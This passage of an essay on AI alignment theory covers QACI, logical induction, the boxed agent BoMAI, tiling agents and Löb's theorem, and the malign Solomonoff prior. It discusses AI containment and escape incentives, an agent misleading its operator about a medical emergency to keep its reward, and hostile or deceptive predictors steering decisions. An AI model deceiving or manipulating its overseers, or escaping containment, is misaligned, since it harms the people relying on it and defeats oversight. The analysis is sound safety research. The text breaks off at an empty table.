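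Christiano called the definition inadequate, but thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. That claim is fair, because every term in the definition is itself defined and critics could say exactly which step they expected to fail. But nobody has proved that H's thinking would end in good values, or that an agent could learn enough about U to act on it.

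### Replacing the brain with a file

Leake's scheme, called question-answer counterfactual intervals or QACI, does not need brain scans. A user saves a large random file, the "question", and later saves a second file, the "answer". The AI receives both. It considers many possible worlds, as AIXI does, and looks for where the question file occurs in each. It then imagines a different file in that place and works out what the answer file would have contained. One real interval, perhaps a day at a desk, thus defines the user's answer to any question. If the user ends one imagined day by writing notes for the next, the AI can chain as many days as the user wants.

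Finding the file is an easier version of finding diamond inside a program, because a random file has an exact definition. Suppose the file is 1,000 bits long, and a 60-bit rule can locate it on the user's disk. A rule that contains the file itself needs at least 1,000 bits, so a preference for short rules favours the 60-bit rule by a factor of about 2⁹⁴⁰. Backup copies are harder to exclude, because a rule that finds the backup may be just as short. Changing the backup would not change what the user read that morning, so the rule has to find a copy that influenced the answer, which brings back some of the difficulty.

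*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* asks the AI to make only one decision, because that decision can be to run the AI again with different inputs. It suggests that the imagined user could also choose the AI's decision theory and work out how an embedded agent should reason. *Indirect decision theory* similarly aims for the action with the best expected result, but argues that people can leave it to the AI to work out exactly what "if the AI does this" should mean, which nobody has yet specified. Delegation makes the definition shorter, but the AI still needs a way to reason about its actions before the delegated answer arrives, and a poor starting method could keep it from finding the better one.

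In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson built up the mathematics from the bottom and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. The paper defines a goal, but nobody has proved that pursuing it would be safe. Using it would also require an AI that can make good guesses about what a person would have written on a hypothetical day.

Christiano changed his definition in 2021, in work on getting an AI to report what it knows. He now wanted to define the goal through questions that a capable AI should find easy. People in the real world, under the AI's protection, say what they want their future to look like, and they can hand the decision on to slightly later and wiser versions of themselves. This avoids strange beings like H, whom the AI may be unable to predict. However, a later person may realise that the AI went wrong years ago but not want to report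 it, because correcting the mistake would lead to a different future in which this person never exists. Christiano thought it was unclear how to deal with this.

### Betting on the digits of pi

An agent that pursues U has to estimate the result of a calculation that it can't run. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. By that standard, nobody should be uncertain about any digit of pi, since pi's definition determines them all. Hutter and others had found ways to assign consistent probabilities to all mathematical statements, but no computer could calculate those probabilities.

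In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues replaced this ideal with one that a computer can reach. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price works as a probability. Each day a theorem prover publishes a few more proofs, and the market sets new prices.

The traders are computer programs. On day n, each trader can take a number of steps that grows only polynomially in n (for example, n²) to decide how much it would buy or sell at each possible price. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A loss or gain is possible if it would occur under some assignment of true and false that fits the proofs published so far. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader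 exploits it.

Suppose the market prices a statement at 0.60 and its opposite at 0.50. A trader can sell one share of each for 1.10 and must pay out exactly 1.00, whichever is true. If this mispricing continued, the trader could make unlimited money at no risk. A market that meets the criterion must therefore stop mispricing statements in this way.

The market can give sensible probabilities to statements before anyone has a proof. Suppose that each day it has to price a new statement of the form "this far-off digit of pi is a 7", about a digit the theorem prover won't reach for a long time. If the market keeps charging 5 cents a share, a trader can buy one share in each of 100 such statements for 5 dollars. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7, so about ten shares will pay a dollar each and the trader will double its money. It then waits for those digits to be proved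 and bets again, never risking more than its first stake. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents. If some quick program could predict these digits, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to follow the program's predictions instead.

The proof that such a market exists also gives an algorithm for computing one. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one, giving each a limited budget. A theorem about continuous functions then guarantees that there are prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. For example, if it would buy below 60 cents and sell above 60 cents, the right price is 60 cents. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to the exact ones that the trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on. Its total profit therefore never exceeds 1 dollar.

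Each day's prices take a finite time to compute, but that time grows extremely fast. A direct check of the traders' positions has to consider every way of assigning true or false to the statements, and 100 unrelated statements have about 10³⁰ such assignments. The criterion also applies only in the long run, so the market would still satisfy it if someone replaced the prices for the first billion days with nonsense.

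Logical induction is the clearest success of the three constructions as a solution to a problem that had seemed to require infinite computation. It precisely defines good reasoning under limited time, and the paper proves that these markets learn to trust their own future prices. It helps less with U. The market learns about far-off digits because somebody eventually computes them and the bets pay out. Nobody will ever run H and T, so an agent would have to learn about U from easier questions, which might not be similar enough. Logical induction also has no goals and doesn't choose actions.

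### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that seeks reward as AIXI does but is meant to have no reason to take over the world to get more.

BoMAI's computer stands in a locked room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0. Cohen and colleagues designed the room to block every known way information could leave it.

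Suppose an episode has 20 steps and honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per step, or 16 in total. BoMAI could instead persuade the operator to leave after ten steps and build a machine that would eventually give it a large reward. But it would have earned at most 10 by the time the operator left, and the machine's later rewards would not count, because any power BoMAI gains in the outside world comes too late to increase its reward for the episode.

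The agent still has to learn how to earn reward, and learning can be dangerous. Cohen considered methods in which the agent explores by itself, and found that its curiosity could lead it to try killing everyone just to see what happened. So when BoMAI explores, a human mentor chooses its actions for a whole episode. The probability of calling the mentor is

p = min(1, η × expected information gain)

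where η is a positive number that the designer picks, and the information gain measures how much the episode would change BoMAI's beliefs about the world and about the mentor. The more it still has to learn, the more often it asks.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the hypotheses BoMAI considers include the true world and the mentor's true way of acting. They prove that the squares of BoMAI's exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the probability of exploring tends to zero. If that probability were 1/i in episode i, for example, BoMAI would call the mentor about 14 times in the first million episodes. They also prove that BoMAI's predictions become accurate for both its own behaviour and the mentor's, and that in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They call this human-level intelligence and suspect that BoMAI would do far better than a human.

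### What the safety of the room depends on

Ending the episode when the door opens is not enough, because BoMAI may be wrong about where its reward comes from. It could hypothesize that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter later. Both hypotheses fit all the evidence if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. Under the second, BoMAI has a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that leads to tampering.

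Cohen and colleagues deal with this by limiting the memory that a hypothesis can use during an episode. Each hypothesis is a program with ℓ cells of memory for use during an episode and unlimited memory for use between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode needs only enough cells to describe the room. A program that also tracks outside events as they happen should need more. If β is 0.01, five extra cells reduce a program's weight by a factor of 10¹⁰.

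In the safety theorem, a hypothesis is benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on anything in the outside world that BoMAI's actions in that episode could have caused. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign hypotheses approaches 1. This depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one.

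The assumption is plausible, since describing a room and a city usually takes more memory than describing the room alone. But the theorem requires it to hold for every accurate program, including very strange ones, and Cohen and colleagues have not proved it. Their evidence comes from a public leaderboard of game-playing programs, where the better-than-average programs used more memory in larger environments. They present this only as a sign that people could test the assumption.

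The theorems are also in tension with one another. The proof about exploration shows that the expected sum of the squared probabilities is at most

η × Ent / (w(mentor) × w(world))

where Ent measures BoMAI's initial uncertainty and each w is the prior weight of the truth. The designer makes β small for safety, but this also shrinks the weight of the true world. If describing the room takes 1,000 cells and β is 0.01, that weight is at most about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and the limit on exploration is multiplied by at least 10²⁰⁰⁰. A real room with a person in it would need far more cells. BoMAI might learn much faster than this, but the theorem does not promise it, and the safety theorem says nothing about what the agent does before it settles on benign hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues expect that it would quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside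 world to make plans there. They admit that this part of their case is informal.

An unambitious agent can also be unhelpful. BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is right. Suppose an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because a frightened operator would leave the room, which would end the reward. When a reader raised this case, Cohen accepted that BoMAI is reliable only for tasks that an operator can judge without leaving the room.

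Cohen and colleagues suggest that the operators return after each failure, knowing more, and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its last proposal. But that argument would also be designed to convince, so they would need an argument against it too, and so on. With ten possible replies at each stage, five stages give 100,000 lines of argument. BoMAI might also win high rewards by persuading the operator of harmful beliefs, which the operator would still hold after leaving the room. Cohen thought this was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because BoMAI gains nothing from what happens outside. That reduces the risk, but a persuasive idea can spread without further help from the agent that invented it.

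Running BoMAI would mean simulating the whole world and a vast number of alternatives, which Cohen and colleagues call wildly intractable. The room, the episodes and the rule about the door don't require that much computing power. Cohen and colleagues hope the designers of a practical general intelligence can reuse these features, with a new analysis of whether they still work.

Cohen has since tried to make an agent safe without a sealed room. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), he and Hutter describe an agent that plans for the worst of a set of plausible worlds and can hand control to a mentor when it expects to do badly by itself. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, and that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. This agent is impractical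 too, but the first guarantee is valuable because it covers the agent's whole life and not just its distant future.

### From the ideal program to one that runs

Jessica Taylor, the MIRI researcher who wrote as jessicat in the 2015 debate, required that a real computer be able to approximate any ideal method a theorist uses. Her condition allows Solomonoff's method, searching for a proof that is known to exist, and finding the best input to any function.

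She proposed designing an aligned AI around Solomonoff's method first, then asking whether practical methods such as deep learning predict well enough to replace it. Programmers often work this way when they call a sorting routine and rely on the result being in order, without caring how the routine works. If an aligned design relied only on its predictor being accurate, engineers could swap in better predictors as they invented them.

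Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* shows what such a swap might look like. It defines a person's considered judgement by an ideal process and uses a program called Predict to estimate the result. For each question, the system has a 1% chance of asking the person for help. Otherwise it uses Predict's guess about what the person would have said. Predict can't tell in advance which questions the person will answer, so it has to try to predict every answer accurately.

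This saves a lot of work, and if Predict were perfect, nothing would be lost. But if Predict gives a disastrous answer to just one of the 10,000 questions, the chance that the person is answering that one is 1%. A predictor can therefore have an excellent record and still cause the disaster that the ideal version rules out.

Whether a safety guarantee survives approximation depends on which properties of the ideal method the proof used. Solomonoff's method has a proven limit on its total error in any computable environment. For a trained network, there is usually only evidence that its average error is low on data like its training data. A design that is safe with Solomonoff's method may therefore be unsafe with a trained network, especially if it searches for unusual plans that the training data don't cover. BoMAI's proof relies instead on a strict penalty for memory use when the agent chooses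 a hypothesis. Ordinary training imposes no such penalty, so a network in BoMAI's room might predict every reward correctly and still have learned to value what happens after the door opens.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues found a case of this kind in a method developers already use. Developers who train a language model with rewards often penalise it for moving too far from a base model that imitates human writing, to stop it from doing anything a person would not do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) shows that this can fail because the base model only predicts what people would do, and its predictions are sometimes uncertain.

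Suppose something happens that never occurred in the training data, and the predictor gives a probability of 1/1,000 to people responding by repeating some simple action from then on. An agent that does so incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however long it continues. If a real person would repeat the action with probability 1/2 at each step, the penalty for 100 repetitions measured against that person would be 100 × ln 2, or about 69. The approximation makes the penalty for the strange behaviour ten times smaller, so an agent trying to keep its penalty low has a reason to bring about unprecedented events. Cohen and colleagues think today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but their experiment with a language model gave some evidence that it matters in practice. Their proposed remedy, so far only theoretical, is an imitator that gives an action a low probability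 unless it is confident that a person would take it, and asks for help when it is unsure.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Cohen wrote with Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with honest probabilities but has no goals in the world. By design, its answers should approach the exact Bayesian ones as it gets more computing power, making it safer. This meets Taylor's condition. As with logical induction, though, we can know that an approximation will eventually be right without knowing how wrong it is today.

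Even a practical and safe design might go unused if it costs too much. Suppose an aligned system needs 1,000 times as much computing power as an unaligned one for the same work, and the price of computing halves every two years. A developer who insists on alignment would then be about 20 years behind one who does not. Taylor expected that schemes like Christiano's might need different or better capabilities than an unaligned project would, so general progress in AI would not help both equally. For this reason, Christiano has long held that an aligned method must come close to the cost and performance of the unaligned method it replaces. A proof that assumes unlimited computing power cannot establish this, because it does not account for how much computing power a method needs.

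### Theories that start from a limited computer

The critic who warned Taylor about paradoxes in the 2015 debate blamed them on going to infinity too early in an argument. He wanted to start with a theory of agents with a fixed amount of computing power and let that amount grow only in the last step. Some current alignment work is closer to his advice.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, studies how to explain what a trained neural network does. The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is to run it on many random inputs, but a million runs will probably miss a disaster that happens once in a billion. In 2025 ARC organised its theoretical work around a method that would instead estimate this behaviour from the network's internal structure. The method would have to be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing, so the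 problem includes a limit on computing power from the start.

*A computational no-coincidence principle*, published by ARC in 2025, states a related conjecture about circuits. A reversible circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has 2²⁰ inputs, about a million, whose last ten bits are 0. In a random circuit, about one in 1,024 of these inputs, or roughly 1,000 in all, should give an output that also ends in ten 0s. If a circuit has no such input, its structure almost certainly explains why. The conjecture is that one fast program can recognise every circuit like this, of any size, when given a fairly short piece of advice about it, and that the same program rejects at least 99% of random circuits whatever advice it receives. The advice need not be a full proof. ARC hopes that similar explanations could reveal whether a network would behave badly in rare situations. It is a long way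 from that, and in 2026 it published a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters as a challenge for others to explain.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme stays closer to the agents in this section. She wants to prove how much reward an agent loses while it learns, for agents that could run in a feasible amount of time. AIXI and BoMAI must have the exact truth among their hypotheses, but a realistic agent can't, because the world is much larger than the agent. In Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe only part of the world. For example, it might specify that every second bit the agent sees is a 0 and leave the other bits open. The agent then chooses the plan with the best guaranteed result, whatever the open part turns out to be.

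In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved limits on the losses of such agents for a broad class of decision problems. These limits mostly concern how much experience an agent needs, and a method that learns from little experience may still need an impractical amount of computing. Kosoy has also sketched how an agent might use mathematical definitions to identify its user and what that user wants. The sketch, called PreDCA, inspired Leake's QACI, but nobody has yet turned it into a runnable program.

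## When does assuming unlimited computing power mislead?

Theorists who assume unlimited computing power can't run their programs, so they have to find flaws in them by reading and arguing. The assumption can also make a hard problem trivial, or replace it with a problem that no real agent would have.

### An agent that builds its successor

A capable AI might rewrite its own code or build a better machine to replace itself. Whoever aligned the first machine would want the second to have the same goals, and the second may build a third. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls it "tiling" when agents repeatedly create similar or slightly better versions of themselves. For a 99% chance that an agent could improve itself a billion times without damaging its goals, the chance of a mistake at each step must be about 1 in 100 billion. Few people would trust informal reasoning that far, so theorists turned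 to mathematical proof.

Assuming unlimited computing power can mislead when a solution relies on an agent exactly simulating its possible successors. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate each successor in every situation, work out the consequences of everything it would do, and build the best one. But an exact simulation has to carry out every step the successor would take, so the agent needs at least as much computing power as the successor. The method therefore fails when the successor is the more powerful machine, which is the case people care about.

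The difficulty was trusting a machine whose choices nobody can predict. Anyone who could have predicted all of Deep Blue's moves could have played chess as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't do either, but they understood how it chose its moves and had good reason to expect it to play well. So theorists also required the agent to approve its successor by reasoning about how the successor makes decisions, without knowing what it will decide. They call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

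Theorists can add this requirement without giving up unlimited computing power. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered agents that take an action only after proving from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. Suppose such an agent has unlimited time to search for proofs and is considering a successor that would follow the same rule with the same axioms. The successor will act only if it has a proof that its action is safe. To conclude from this that the action will be safe, the agent would have to prove from T that everything provable from T is true.

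### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem that creates a problem for the agent. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that the theorem applies to any logical system at least as powerful as ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove the sentence "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then X is true." Assume that "if X is provable, then X is true" is provable.

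1. Suppose L is provable. A proof is something one can check mechanically, so "L is provable" is provable too. Together with L, this gives a proof of X.
2. The axioms are strong enough for the reasoning in step 1. So "if L is provable, then X is provable" is itself provable.
3. Combining step 2 with the assumption gives a proof of "if L is provable, then X is true." But that sentence is L, so L is provable.
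4. By step 1, X is provable.

Now let X be "2 + 2 = 5". If the agent could prove that T is trustworthy about this sentence, it could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and T would be worthless. Or let X be "the successor's action b is safe." The agent can't prove that a proof of X would be reliable unless it can already prove X. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, the agent has to check each of the successor's actions itself, which the new requirement was supposed to avoid.

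An agent that reasons from a set of axioms T can prove that some weaker set is trustworthy, and then build a successor that uses the weaker set. But as Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, each generation then has a weaker theory than the one before. If the designers start by stacking ten assumptions on top of arithmetic, each stating that the system below it is trustworthy, the agent can have ten generations of successors.

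Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests forbidding the second agent to act, so that it only helps the first to find proofs. The first agent can then check each proof before acting on it. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the helper could be far more capable than the first agent, though it could not be its successor. For an agent that rewrites itself, the paper similarly suggests restricting which parts of its code it may change.

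### How much of the obstacle was real?

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can build a successor it considers 99.99% trustworthy without proving that the axioms are sound. Small doubts add up over many generations if each step has its own chance of going wrong. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps is only about 37%. But a doubt about axioms that every generation shares doesn't grow, because it is the same doubt each time.

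Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents would keep their goals. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in.

One of their assumptions is that the agent knows its future choices perfectly. A set of unsigned research notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, examines what happens if this knowledge is slightly wrong. According to the notes, an error of size ε weakens the result by at most ε, so the agent might prefer some change to itself by up to that amount. To rule out such a preference completely, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, in every situation that its changes could bring about.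 Perfect knowledge of future choices is close to the exact simulation that made the first version trivial, so it matters how much of that knowledge the agent needs.

Others have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and that most models of agents in game theory and computer science use one of these logics. The paper offers two logics that block Löb's argument, but a designer would still have to show that an agent using either one builds good successors.

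A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about the tiling research, wondered whether people need to solve the problem. People might instead keep the learning algorithm fixed and let the AI it trains become very powerful. This would be enough if they could do what they needed with such an AI before anyone let one redesign itself completely.

The history of this problem supports both sides. Assuming unlimited computing power hid the difficulty at first, but theorists noticed and stated what was missing without building anything. They then spent years on an obstacle that comes partly from their decision to use proofs. Hibbard had already said in 2014 that AI's recent successes came from a shift away from logic and towards statistical learning. But people who expected probabilities to solve the problem still had to show how, and the first basic results are recent.

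### A symbol in place of an answer

AIXI's formula has no place for damage to the agent, because a barrier separates the agent from its world. Suppose a theorist removes the barrier and repairs the formula by defining the value of an action a as

V(a) = E(a) + R(a)

Here E(a) is the reward the agent expects if it goes on working normally, and R(a), called a residual term, is the expected value of everything the action does to the agent's own hardware and thinking. The formula now covers anvils, drugs and power cuts, and it is hard to name a case it leaves out, but nobody has explained how to calculate R(a).

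For example, a robot can earn 8 by walking under a crane or 5 by going round it. Going round is perfectly safe, so R is 0 for that choice. The robot should walk under the crane only if R for doing so is above −3. To find out, it has to consider how a falling load might damage its processor, what the damaged robot would do next, and how bad that would be. This was the whole difficulty of reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner, and the new formula represents it as R without solving it.

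R, like the undefined "goodness of the move" in a chess program, has no exact definition, so a larger computer would not help. On paper, though, it is easy to mistake R for a quantity that is exactly defined but would take too long to calculate, like the weights in the Solomonoff prior.

Using an undefined term can be legitimate. Turner used one for the formula for human preferences, but he stated that it was an assumption and later removed it. A theorist can also define a residual term piece by piece. The proof that AIXI treats its own death like a reward of 0 forever defines part of R, because it determines how much AIXI loses by dying, though not how much it loses by surviving with altered goals.

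### Problems that a limited agent would not have

In the comments on Soares's 2015 essay for MIRI, Cannell suggested that a lot of computing power might make alignment harder. An agent with that much computing power would naturally predict the world far into the future, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with time. If each day can go in ten ways, a 30-day month can go in 10³⁰ ways. Its designers then have to write a goal that scores all of these futures sensibly, including many that nobody has imagined.

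Cannell proposed starting with a small model of the world and letting the model and the goal grow together. He argued that children must learn this way. Human DNA has no room for an adult's full set of values, and an infant's brain couldn't use them anyway without an adult's picture of the world.

Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power can leave some of it unused, so extra power can't make the problem harder. This is correct as a claim about which problems have solutions.

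Cannell was referring to the difficulty of finding the right algorithm. His example was simulating an infinite universe. Someone who imagines a vast computer will think about how to store and update the whole universe, which draws attention away from a better idea. A program can calculate only what it needs to show, as some games do, so that its running time doesn't depend on the size of the world.

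Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, accepted that extra power might not make the problem literally harder, but said the assumption could make researchers look in the wrong place. Suppose ten designs would run on a real computer and two of them are safe. Unlimited computing power allows 990 more designs, of which 18 are safe. The number of safe designs rises from 2 to 20, consistent with Soares's reply, but their share falls from 20% to 2%. Researchers don't pick designs at random, and brute-force designs are often the easiest to think of. Whether the assumption helps or wastes time depends on whether those designs suggest practical ones, and Soares's reply doesn't settle that for alignment.

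Sotala thought the diamond problem showed how assuming unlimited computing power can mislead. AIXI has enough computing power to predict everything from one detailed model, so it makes sense to worry about what happens when that model no longer contains carbon atoms. An agent with limited computing power never has one true model. It uses rough models most of the time and a detailed one where the extra precision is worth the computing time, as a driver thinks about pistons only when the car breaks down. It also builds its detailed models to serve goals it already has, which are defined in terms of the rough ones.

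For such an agent, Sotala said, the original question doesn't make sense. The designer has to ensure that the agent connects "carbon atom" in one model with the right arrangement of particles in another, and that it judges results by the same concept whichever model it is using. He expected ordinary AI researchers to solve this problem through experiments, because any AGI would need a solution. He was partly right, since language models have learned such concepts, but it is still unknown whether an agent would keep pursuing them.

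Soares admits in a footnote to his essay for MIRI that his picture is simplified. He says a realistic agent would not predict every outcome and then rank them all, because that would waste effort on obviously bad ones. In another footnote, he suspects that a brute-force method for building models with many levels would be much easier to scale down than Solomonoff's method. If someone found such a method, it would be a good answer to Sotala.

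Eli Sennesh wanted researchers to begin with a finite amount of computing power and take the limit last, as another commenter had urged in the debate with Taylor. The order can change the result, as it does for the proportion of whole numbers that are even. Half of the first 1,000 are even, and the proportion stays at about half however far one counts. But someone who starts with the infinite set can repeatedly list two odd numbers and then one even number, without ever running out of either. Only a third of the numbers in that list are even, so the infinite set alone does not determine the proportion.

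Sennesh saw a similar problem with two agents that can each compute for as long as they like. If each tries to predict the other by simulating it, neither can finish. If one is limited to 1,000 steps and the other to 500, the simulations must stop, and each agent has to guess the rest. He also wanted safety theorems that account for an agent's resources. One might show that as an agent's computing power grows, it becomes less certain of its goal and acts more cautiously until people train it further, with a limit on how quickly this happens.

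His advice was good, and logical induction, some of MIRI's best work, ended up close to it. But reflective oracles show that assuming unlimited computing power doesn't always lead to paradox.

### Hostile programs in the prior

A brute-force search uses all the computing power it is given, whereas a designer can leave some unused. With an unlimited computer, someone could generate every program of up to 100 megabytes and keep the shortest one that passes a set of tests. In some programming languages, the candidates would include programs that tamper with the tests. The search might also run programs that simulate suffering minds. People who write a single program by hand have much less reason to worry about either problem.

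Solomonoff's method considers every program that fits the data, and Christiano argued that some of these programs contain intelligent beings who would deliberately steer its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail. Suppose the method has to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. A second simulates our universe from its beginning and then finds the keyboard. The second program could be shorter than the first, because the universe may have begun in a simpler state than the room is in now, and the prior doesn't penalize long running times. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types.

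The shortest program sometimes takes a detour, which is why it might go through another universe. Xu imagines a version of Python in which people have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so a program with 1,000 letters would need only about 1,040 with exec, compared with 10,000 if written directly. If the new language also had safety checks that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would avoid them.

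A universe with intelligent life may not take long to describe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He guesses that the rules, a suitable starting pattern and an instruction for reading an output from the grid might take 16 bytes, and allows a range of 10 to 1,000. He thinks describing the situation of someone using the Solomonoff prior to make an important decision would take at least a million bytes, so describing a universe with life as well would add very little to the length.

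*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* imagines a civilisation that spreads through its universe and discovers that its laws of physics are extremely simple in a particular model of computation. Its members could work out that programs simulating them have a large weight in the Solomonoff prior, and look for the places where such programs would read an output. If they wanted to influence other universes, they could put accurate predictions there for as long as necessary. Then, when somebody used the prior to make an important decision, such as which program to run next, the civilisation could change the prediction.

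If the program that simulates the civilisation is 10 bits shorter than the honest program, its weight in the Solomonoff prior is 1,024 times as large. Observations can't change that ratio until the two programs' predictions differ. The civilisation can also concentrate on the users it is most likely to influence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that different universal machines give different priors and different predictions, so a given universe will have a short description on some machines and a long one on others. Xu guesses that the civilisation might care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and one decision in a thousand. Ignoring the rest would multiply its influence by between a billion and a trillion, which is equivalent to shortening its program by about 30 to 40 bits.

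### Objections to the argument

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then turn hostile without extra instructions for the change, because the simulated beings inside it decide on the plan themselves. This is a good answer to the objection that such instructions would make the program longer than an honest one. The program only has to specify the beings' universe, and their behaviour follows from its laws.

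Civilisations with different aims might cancel one another out. Xu replies that one simple universe could outweigh the rest, or that a hundred equal rivals could agree to each interfere 1% of the time. The civilisations would also need a lot of computing power to simulate other universes. Xu grants that this could deter them, although some universes may have plenty of it.

Other critics doubted that the beings could find the right place to put their predictions. If they know nothing about which part of their world a program reads, they can only guess. Defenders replied that the beings can always guess at random, and should do better than chance by thinking about the question. Nobody has calculated how much better, though the argument depends on such quantities.

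In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) explains why he moved from scepticism to partial agreement. He had thought that if ideal reasoning implies we may be in a simulation, we should believe it, in which case nobody has attacked us. He now thinks Solomonoff's method is mistaken because it doesn't account for running on a computer, and so assigns too low a probability to getting its data from a robot's camera instead of the inside of a star. A program that models the real world directly needs extra bits to specify this viewpoint. Simulators who care only about influencing decisions would choose such viewpoints anyway, so their program needs far fewer extra bits.

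Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The other universe has to be simple, develop intelligent life fairly quickly, and have enough computing power. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. The hostile hypothesis also becomes less probable whenever it predicts interference that doesn't happen. If it starts out as probable as the honest one and gives interference a 50% chance at each important moment, ten such moments without interference reduce its probability to about 0.1%. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, and he is unsure whether the question matters for alignment at all.

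In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader proposed using only programs below a fixed length and running time. The total error would still have a limit, as it does for Solomonoff's method. Another reader replied that a limit on total error can't rule out hostile programs. For an environment of 1,000 bits, it allows hundreds of complete mistakes, and a hostile program may need only one. The second reader added that a limit on running time would usually exclude exact simulations of our universe, so the method would have to rely on a cleverer program that predicts efficiently, and that program might have goals of its own.

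David Matolcsi argued in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that Christiano's case doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior and can be replaced by a more general argument. If he is right, limiting an agent's computing power would not remove the danger, because a limited agent might also suspect that it was in somebody's simulation. Critics of such arguments say that an agent can protect itself by acting as if it were outside any simulation. Others reply that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply this rule, and those beliefs may already be corrupt.

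Nobody has produced an accepted proof of the argument or a decisive refutation. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts going back to 2018, of which Wyeth's is the most recent. Interest in Solomonoff's method has grown, and Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly propose it as part of the explanation of deep learning. But Christiano's argument depends most on the method's ability to simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves. A trained network does a limited calculation for each prediction and can't do this, so the resemblance is weakest on that point.

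Real predictors could have a related problem without any imaginary universes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking a model to predict a full solution to alignment published a year from now. The model might predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI, and output its best guess at what that AI would write to manipulate its readers. Even a rough guess could be dangerous. This version is much easier to take seriously because the hostile author would be an AI in our own world.

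Christiano's argument matters when theorists assume unlimited computing power, even if no real machine ever has the problem. Wentworth took good prediction for granted to concentrate on what else might go wrong. But if the ideal predictor might be hostile, a design that needs a trustworthy predictor to be safe can't rely on Solomonoff's method. Theorists then have to change the ideal, for example by penalising memory or running time, and check what they lose.

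### What to check before dropping a constraint

Before simplifying a problem, a researcher should name the constraint being dropped and any others that disappear with it, such as the requirement that the agent be part of its world. In the first version of the successor problem, the important constraint was that the successor might be more powerful than its maker.

Next, the researcher should confirm that something confusing remains. If the paper is suspiciously easy, the simplification may have removed the hard part. The researcher should then state exactly what was removed and add it back as a new requirement, as theorists did when they asked the agent to trust a successor it couldn't predict. The researcher should also ask whether the new difficulty is the original one or a product of the chosen tools, as may be true of the difficulty raised by Löb's theorem.

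Writing the program down is the best protection against residual terms. It doesn't have to run, but each function it calls must have a definition or appear on a list of things still to solve. Here is how four of the simplifications compare:

| Simplified problem | What it leaves out | What remains confusing | Is the program complete? | Way back to a real computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
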